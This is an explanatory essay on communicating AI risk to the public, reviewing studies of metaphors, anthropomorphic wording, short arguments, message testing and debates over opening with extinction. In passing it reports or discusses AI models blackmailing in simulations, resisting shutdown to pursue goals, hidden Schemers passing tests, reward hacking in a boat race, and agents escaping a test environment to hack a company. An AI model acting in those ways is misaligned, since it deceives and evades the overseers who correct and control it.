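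None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Three had only about 250 participants each, which could have been too few to detect a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, 53% of those who read the beast metaphor put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of those who read the virus metaphor and 56% of those who read no metaphor. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, participants moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, apparently just from reading about rising crime.

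Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that public opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier work, but reported that the metaphors still had an effect. They argued that researchers need up-to-date measurements of what people think about a metaphor's subject. The format of the questions might also explain some of the disagreement. The original experiments let people suggest any solution, while Steen and colleagues had them rank a list of five measures. But format can't explain all of it, because the original team also found effects with lists.

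These studies suggest that a metaphor can sometimes affect opinions, but not reliably by as much as 17 or 18 percentage points. The effect may be even smaller for AI, because many people now have experience of it and firm views about it, whereas nobody had any experience of Addison.

The same studies are a reason to test a metaphor for AI against a plain version of the same text. Suppose a campaigner shows people a paragraph comparing AI to nuclear weapons and finds that support for regulation rises. A plain paragraph about the same dangers might have raised support just as much. To find out whether the comparison made a difference, the campaigner would need to show the plain paragraph to a similar group.

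### Human-like language about AI

Many writers object to saying that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", because such words may lead readers to overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific between January and May 2026, and had 815 participants after excluding people who failed a reading test.

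Each person read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest videos or products). Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each set. One version of the language-model set said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth, smaller group of 97 read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings and an Anthropic report on simulated blackmail by AI models.

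Participants answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers measured the effect of human-like language by subtracting the average change among people who read the plain version from the average change among people who read the human-like one. For example, both groups who read about language models became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale, so the difference was zero.

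The researchers then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of roughly the size the researchers thought plausible. They counted factors above 3 as moderate evidence and factors above 10 as strong.

With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence that human-like language had no effect. The exception, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The evidence was weaker for language models alone: seven measures favoured no effect and six, including loss of control, were inconclusive. So the study is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Hou and colleagues also note that people might respond to human-like language after years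 of exposure to it.

This agrees with two earlier studies they cite. Inie and colleagues found in 2024 that human-like descriptions didn't affect people's overall trust in AI products, and Dorsch and Deroy found much the same in 2025 about calling a car's AI "trustworthy".

The text about dangers did change people's views, though Hou and colleagues only compared its readers' answers before and after reading, not with the answers of the other groups. They found very strong evidence that these readers became less positive about AI's effect on society, and strong evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the main subject of many warnings.

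The published averages allow a comparison that the researchers didn't test:

| Measure, on a five-point scale | Change after the danger text | Change after the four neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Only the question about society was the same before and after. The statements about loss of control were much harder to accept the second time, which would explain why agreement fell in every group. People first had to say whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among people who had read about the dangers, so the text may well have made them more worried about losing control, an effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

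The questions about safety testing also changed. But confidence rose in all four neutral groups and fell in the danger group, which suggests that the text, rather than the new questions, lowered it.

None of these measures shows whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. For example, readers' confidence in safety testing fell, but Anthropic found the blackmail by running artificial simulations designed to reveal such behaviour, so its report describes a test that worked. A reader could sensibly conclude that testing finds serious problems, or that the problems are worse than they had thought. Losing confidence in testing could make a reader's view more or less accurate, depending on how much confidence they started with.

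Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot in writing, and counted the human-like phrases. Those who had read about dangers used more of them afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is inconclusive by their own standard. If the finding is real, warnings about AI may encourage people to think of it as human-like, even when nobody chose the wording to have that effect.

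The study tested verbs and phrasing, so we can't tell from it whether a full comparison, such as gorillas or electricity, would change anyone's mind. It does suggest that writers should focus more on their claims about AI than on whether to say a model "thinks" or "processes". They may still prefer "processes" because it is more accurate, but replacing every "thinks" in a frightening article probably won't make readers much less afraid.

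## Writing a short argument that a newcomer can follow

An argument has to state its reasons, whereas a metaphor can make a conclusion feel right without giving any. A short argument has little room for reasons, and writers who know a subject well often leave out the step a newcomer most needs.

### Simple words and simple ideas

Writers can simplify an argument's words without simplifying its ideas. Replacing "autonomously" with "on its own" makes a sentence easier to read, but the reader still has to take in as many new ideas. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a forum post whose title refers to Yudkowsky's writing, criticises several texts for simplifying only the words.

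A short argument can assume ideas that newcomers don't have. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her collaborator Nathan Young wrote that developers create AI by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". A reader may know every word and still not understand the sentence. One writer rewrote the sentence in a post to explain that a computer learns to produce certain outputs without humans telling it how. A commenter pointed out that "output" is a programmer's word, and preferred a version by the chatbot Claude, in which developers keep adjusting a system until it does "what we want".

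Other texts keep distracting details. A poster for PauseAI illustrated AGI with a machine that makes a chess program. It was meant to show that an AGI can do many different tasks, but one reader thought it meant that an AGI is "an AI which makes a chess AI".

Writers can also compress a text until it no longer sounds human. Grace and Young introduced the comparison between AI and a second species by writing that "an orangutan uses a stick to control juice", while humans control the orangutan. One suggested alternative was to explain that humans dominate chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, and then ask whether chimps are better off for it. One reader preferred the original question, whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, because it led the reader to imagine creating something more powerful. Another replied that apes never invented humans, so we can learn nothing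 about AI from the comparison.

The author hadn't rigorously tested any of the rewrites, and even good ones may reach few people. A drama teacher who read the post thought only about 10 of the 100 people they regularly meet would understand the rewrites in 20 seconds.

*KISS AI Safety*, another forum post, makes its pitch in four simple sentences: companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than us, nobody understands how the machines work, they seem to lie, cheat and manipulate, and if that stays true we will lose control of our future or all die. Any adult can follow each sentence, but the pitch doesn't explain how the third leads to the fourth. People also lie and cheat without destroying civilisation, so a newcomer needs to know why an AI would try to take control and why nobody could stop it. The author thinks *The Terminator* has already given the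 public the basic idea, but the film shows the disaster without giving a reason to expect it.

Another way to shorten an argument is to claim less. Lovre's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has only two premises: AI will probably change life on Earth extremely fast, and people find it hard to steer fast change when powerful groups want different things. Lovre concludes only that the result could be very bad for humans, and makes no claim about what AI systems will want. But Lovre expects more change in a short time than in the whole history of our species, and the argument gives a sceptic who rejects that premise no reason to accept the conclusion.

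### Ten arguments and a test of them

Grace and Young's sentences come from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list they published in 2024. Each entry has a few premises followed by objections. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how they tried the arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 participants.

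Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one text, rated how compelling it was and estimated the risk again. The texts were the ten arguments and a control. Grace and Young presented the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

The average estimate across the polls was 24%, and in the main poll the real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. In that poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If people had changed their answers at random, a gap that large between raising and lowering would still appear about one time in fifteen.

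| Success at raising estimates | Texts |
|---|---|
| Highest | People with far more power may choose a future that others find catastrophic; AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies; events may move too fast for humans to control |
| Middle | AI will be like a second, superior species; capable AI will pursue bad goals; people will hand over decisions to AI that is better at making them |
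| Low | Nobody understands how these powerful systems work; AI will intensify harmful competition; anything with large effects brings large risks; AI will help make music (the control) |
| Lowest | Experts take the risk seriously |

The most successful arguments were about familiar human problems getting out of hand. But with 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each one, so a few different answers could have changed an argument's rank.

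Readers rated the control text third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising estimates. Some readers may have thought it was a good argument about music. Whatever the reason, a writer can't learn much by asking people whether they found an argument compelling.

The argument from expert opinion may have failed because it gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, while the average participant had started at 24%. A commenter suggested that people moved towards the experts' number. If so, the text failed as campaign material, but it did bring readers' estimates closer to those of the experts it cited.

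In the first poll, Grace and Young printed objections under each argument. Of the 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. In later polls, which left the objections out, estimates tended to rise. Grace and Young think the objections caused the difference, which is likely, though they did not randomly assign people to see them. A campaigner might therefore want to leave objections out, but a writer who wants readers to judge the argument well has to include them. The writer could follow each objection with the best reply, as another commenter suggested.

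### From first draft to finished argument

The entry that Grace and Young call "competent non-aligned agents" is close to the main argument of people who fear loss of control. In outline:

1. Humans will build AI "agents", which pursue goals autonomously.
2. Humans won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare.
3. These agents will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
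4. So AI will control most of the future and direct it against human interests.

**Each claim needs its own number.** These premises are already numbered, but the third contains two claims, that the systems will be very capable and that capable systems gain power. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, as AI Impacts does when it objects that there are many kinds of power.

An argument for newcomers should avoid specialist terms. "Agent" makes most people think of spies or estate agents. "AI that can work towards a goal for days without help" is longer but needs no explanation. Similarly, "competent" can be replaced with "better than people at planning, persuading and programming".

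The draft still needs to explain why an AI with a slightly wrong goal would want power. Researchers explain this with "convergent instrumental goals", which are goals that are useful for almost any purpose. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* gives the example of an AI designing a nuclear power plant. The AI might try to get more computing power so that it could do the job better. Even with no wish to live, it might also try to stop people from turning it off, because then it couldn't finish.

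Some writers are tempted to avoid this step by arguing for an easier claim. One commenter on *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* proposed warning people that AI would free dictators from needing loyal subordinates. The commenter expected the AI to overthrow the dictator, but thought the simpler warning would have the same effect on policy. AI-assisted dictatorship is a serious risk in its own right, but a writer who substitutes it for their real concern is relying on readers not to notice, which CFAR's promise to its students would rule out.

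**It helps to mark the weakest premise.** Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects to every part of this argument. For example, she says that "goal-directed" is vague, and that AI systems might not develop goals fundamentally opposed to human values. The draft also omits the premise that, if they did, people would fail to notice or correct the problem in time. That premise is probably the weakest, because engineers can test, retrain and turn off today's systems.

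Readers may doubt a different step of the argument than the writer expects, and the writer can find out by asking about each step separately. Scott Alexander did this in 2016 with readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). On a ten-point scale, they gave 6.8 to the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans, but only 4.8 to the claim that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year. An essay for those readers should give more space to the speed of progress than to who would win.

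**What would show the argument false.** In a story Wilson used, one character notes that AI systems are causing fewer safety incidents, and another replies that they may just be getting better at hiding them. The reply could be right, but if a writer treats incidents as evidence of danger and their absence as evidence of hidden danger, nothing could count against the argument. The writer has to say in advance what result would be reassuring, and accept it if it comes.

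The finished version might read:

1. Companies are building AI systems that can work towards a goal for long periods without help.
2. Engineers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour, so a system can learn the wrong goal. One AI that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles to hit the same targets again and again.
3. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. A system with the wrong goal could therefore try to gain power and avoid correction.
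4. Future systems may be better than people at planning, persuading and programming.
5. People may not notice the problem, or agree on what to do, before they can no longer stop the system. *(This is the weakest step.)*

So people could permanently lose control of AI. This argument would be weaker if engineers learned to predict correctly, before release, what goals a system would pursue in new situations. It would also be weaker if much more capable systems kept accepting correction in tests they couldn't recognise as tests.

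The conclusion uses "could" because several steps use "may", and all the steps together are less likely to be true than any single step. To conclude that disaster is likely, a writer has to give reasons for thinking each step likely.

This version is about twice as long as the draft. A 20-second version could be: "Engineers can't be sure what goals an AI system has learned. A system with the wrong goal might resist being switched off, because then it couldn't reach the goal. If it were more capable than us and we noticed too late, we might not be able to stop it." This still explains why a wrong goal could lead to a struggle for control, but it leaves out the evidence and the ways to show the argument is false.

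### The same treatment for a reassuring argument

Wilson's friends and family often told him that people always panic about new technology and always turn out to be wrong. The opposing view deserves a better argument than this one, which is easy to say but weak because a destroyed civilisation wouldn't be around to serve as a counterexample.

The AI researcher who wrote *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* accepts that sufficiently powerful AI could threaten humanity, but thinks the danger is far enough away for work on both AI's abilities and its safety to continue. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse three popular arguments, including one that people will have many opportunities to intervene. These two ideas can support each other:

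1. To take control from people, an AI system would have to carry out a long plan in the real world while people tried to stop it.
2. Today's systems often fail at ordinary work that takes a person a few hours.
3. Systems will improve gradually enough for early failures to do limited damage and serve as warnings.
4. Companies and governments will act on those warnings, even when it costs them money. *(This is the weakest step.)*

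So AI is unlikely to take control from people in the next ten years.

The argument needs the third step because the unreliability of today's AI shows only that today's AI is safe. A first draft would probably have skipped that step and gone straight to the conclusion. The argument also needs a date, because nobody could ever disprove a claim that the danger is "far away".

This argument would be weaker if AI systems began to work reliably for weeks at a time in ordinary businesses, or if one caused a serious accident and its maker released a more powerful system without fixing the cause. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before is already some evidence against the third step.

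### Parables

A parable can explain a step that would be abstract in a numbered list. One of Wilson's texts adapts a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever wins approval, or Schemers, who want the company for themselves. The child can set tests and watch how the applicants behave, but a clever Schemer will pass every test.

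The story makes it easy to see how a system could perform well in training and still have the wrong goals. But it includes Schemers among the applicants from the start. Whether training produces anything like a Schemer is one of the main points in dispute, and a listener who enjoys the story may assume that it does without noticing. The child also can't test copies of an applicant the way engineers can test copies of a model. A writer who uses the parable could add that nobody knows how often training produces Schemers, if it ever does.

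Yudkowsky and Soares use many parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a longer story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers' control. They want readers to understand how a machine could acquire goals that nobody chose and then defeat people who had every reason to stop it. Their title predicts the outcome without hedging, which makes it memorable but leaves readers no way to agree with only part of it.

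When Soares presented the book at Harvard in March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that today's language models learn from human writing, so they may be better at interpreting human goals than earlier kinds of AI would have been. A defender of the book can reply that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A parable about aliens or genies hides this disagreement because its characters did not learn from human writing.

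### *AI 2027* and its revisions

A scenario tells a story about the future with dates and numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI learns to do AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research even faster. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Telling it step by step helps a newcomer see how progress could suddenly speed up. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and in one of them AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

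Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027* and did not mean the story as a recommendation, but the title made their forecast easy to misread. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and their medians somewhat later. Few people who know only the title would guess that a forecaster can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year and still think it will probably arrive later.

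When Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the change proof that policymakers had been relying on a fantasy. He had already described the AI 2027 scenario as "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said it was practically marketing for AI companies, which raise money by claiming that AGI is near. He is right that events were very unlikely to follow the story exactly, but that is true of any detailed forecast, so it is fairer to ask how close the scenario came.

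The scenario's numbers made that possible to check. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the predicted speed:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
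| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| A leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

The authors graded their own predictions. They gave each category equal weight because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a total of 75% instead. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. Progress on the length of programming tasks was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as a corrected version showed. Even so, few forecasters publish anything that others could grade so closely. Marcus did make one checkable prediction, that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term.

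The forecast dates kept changing. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter estimates again. After METR published its report on Anthropic in November, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

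Other readers of the report were less sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought AI that could fully automate AI research was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Naam found that the length of real research tasks that AI could reliably do at OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

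Forecasters are right to revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but these changes make the year a poor thing to teach. A newcomer will learn more from the feedback loop, along with a range of dates, the month those dates were last revised, and a reason the loop might stall.

The authors have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that is a proposal rather than a forecast like *AI 2027*. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, open data centres to inspectors and tax the proceeds of automation to pay people who lose their jobs. Readers can compare a forecast with events, but for a proposal they have to ask whether it would work and whether they want it.

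### What before-and-after studies found

Several groups have measured people's opinions about AI risk before and after an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after an event at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

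That makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose between seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. They were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so the figures are not estimates of what will happen.

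| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and the results cover only about half of the roughly 180 people there. The speaker co-wrote both the book and the study. There was no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of having just listened to the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the pressure. But people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. A skilful talk in favour of a false claim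 could produce the same pattern. Newcomers gained the most confidence, after about an hour, which should worry anyone who wants people to be well calibrated.

An older study found a similar rise. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch people a news article or video about the danger of AI. According to its *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This study had no control group either. The Observatory counted a higher estimate as success, and grouped lower estimates with unchanged ones as "no effect". One commenter objected to measuring success by how many people have "a new nightmare". Under the Observatory's scoring, Grace and Young's main poll would have succeeded with 20% of participants, and the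 15% who became less worried would have been counted as "no effect".

Wilson's pilot study is weaker still. He gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts to read, and 79% said it made them more concerned. But he didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand, and his question offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which hinted at the answer he expected. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest and an explanation of how AI takes goals literally scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson nevertheless says the study confirms that public opinion is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

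Alexander's 2016 experiment is older but better designed. He assigned more than 3,000 readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, was a placebo. Overall, concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. No AI essay was significantly better than the others. The effect on strangers could be smaller, because the participants regularly read a blog that often discussed AI, Alexander wrote one of the essays, and some participants may have wanted to be polite.

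The two tests that used an unrelated text as a comparison found modest changes, and the largest figures come from studies with no comparison. A good short argument will therefore probably change most readers' views a little or not at all. None of these studies reports asking people to explain the argument in their own words or name its weakest step, so a participant could have become much more worried without having followed it.

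## Choosing which risks to begin with, and who should speak

Nearly all of those studies tested arguments about extinction or loss of control. Some campaigners now think starting with these risks is a mistake, because strangers will listen sooner to a warning about jobs or children. Others think anyone who fears extinction should say so first.

### Three ways to begin

The best argument for opening with extinction is that people learn what the speaker is really worried about. The risk of extinction also explains why someone might want drastic measures, such as an international limit on building the most powerful systems, which a worry about office jobs wouldn't justify. And most people don't reject the idea. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates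 agreed in 2024.

The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a technology founder, argues against opening with extinction risk when addressing the general public. But it credits the campaign group ControlAI with using that opening to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. The opening may work better in a private meeting with a politician than on a leaflet.

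People who favour opening with present harms argue that the public can check these harms and already cares about them. In 2023 *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Some who take this view think the risk of extinction is baseless speculation, so they would discuss only present harms. Others, like the founder, take extinction seriously but think warning about it fails to mobilise anyone.

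The founder points out that about 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and the neighbours of a data centre have their own water and electricity bills to protect. They might be happy for the company to build it somewhere else.

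A third approach starts with present harms and moves on to catastrophic ones. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that separate worries about AI will merge into one political cause, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into "the environment". The founder's example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. The Act now covers far more than the harm that prompted it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this may not happen with AI, because public pressure could fade after a shallow measure such as an age limit on chatbots.

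### How Americans ranked eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which themes would be most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

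Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose three people each see the same four messages:

| Person | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Extinction |
| Ben | Children | Extinction |
| Carla | Jobs | Weapons |

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

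Jobs gets (2 − 0)/3 = +0.67, children +0.33, weapons −0.33 and extinction −0.67. In the real survey, each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so they saw each of the 18 about three times.

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages. This is an advantage over asking them to rate each message out of ten, because many people give nearly everything an eight.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which did well whichever wording people saw. Messages about weapons scored modestly, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last "across all demographics".

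MaxDiff scores are purely relative. Every question adds one point to one message and takes one from another, so the scores always sum to zero, however good the messages are. Extinction would still have scored −0.67 if Ana, Ben and Carla had rated every message at least seven out of ten, or if they had found all four boring. So last place doesn't show that extinction messages put people off.

The survey also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. It didn't ask what people believed before and after, and it had no comparison group that read something else. A false message such as "AI will take every office job by Christmas" might easily beat a careful sentence about junior hiring. Grace and Young's control text about music showed that people can call a text compelling without being persuaded by it.

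One badly received message can also lower a theme's average. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health, where the other two messages averaged about zero. A different set of three extinction messages might have scored higher, or even lower.

Trippenbach and colleagues are open about wanting to mobilise the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they present the test as validating their argument that extinction messages don't work. The ranking could still be right, but it would be more convincing if people who favour extinction messages had written the ones tested.

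### Whether jobs are really the best opening

Other evidence supports the low ranking of extinction better than the high ranking of jobs. The founder's post reports a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

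The environment wasn't among Seismic's six themes, so it couldn't have ranked first there. The two studies also took place in different countries and used different questions. Extinction came last in both, which is some reason to think that result would hold elsewhere. But the index only compares the themes with each other, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

Warnings about jobs may worry people without making them want the government to act. People in Seismic's own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made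 people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported measures such as retraining.

This experiment tested whether it matters how soon the danger is, and didn't compare jobs with other themes. Still, its result should be discouraging for campaigners who expect people to demand action once they hear they could lose their jobs next year.

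The founder also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing Seismic's five-country survey. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same survey, say it has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions. Until someone explains the difference, the reported fall isn't reliable evidence that extinction messages are backfiring.

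### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he criticises the survey, saying that people use vague notions of extinction as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

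Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, the first and third with Americans and the second with Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

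Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
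| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four *p*-values would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted figures allow for this.

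The headlines did make AI seem more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one result looks like distraction, a 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of present harms in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the threshold and didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every harm instead of one from each category. In the first experiment, the existential headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing present harms.

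So a speaker who opens with extinction probably won't make an audience care less about biased hiring software, at least not straight away. This removes one objection to opening with extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so moves people to act.

The critics can also reply that their worry was always about institutions rather than individual readers. Newspapers have limited space, funders have limited money, and a government that spends a year preparing for superintelligence may have no time to deal with hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To settle that, researchers would have to track budgets and parliamentary time.

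### A real incident in place of famous names

The research firm Engagious tried moving from present harms to catastrophic ones within a single message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence.

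The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to newer problems, and then to catastrophes people might cause with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans on its own. It ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch".

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real event from July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect"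 on both conservatives and liberals, who no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

It makes sense that an event would persuade people more than a famous name, because listeners can look the event up and don't have to trust a man who is selling the product he warns about. But Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, so nobody outside the firm can tell how large the effect was.

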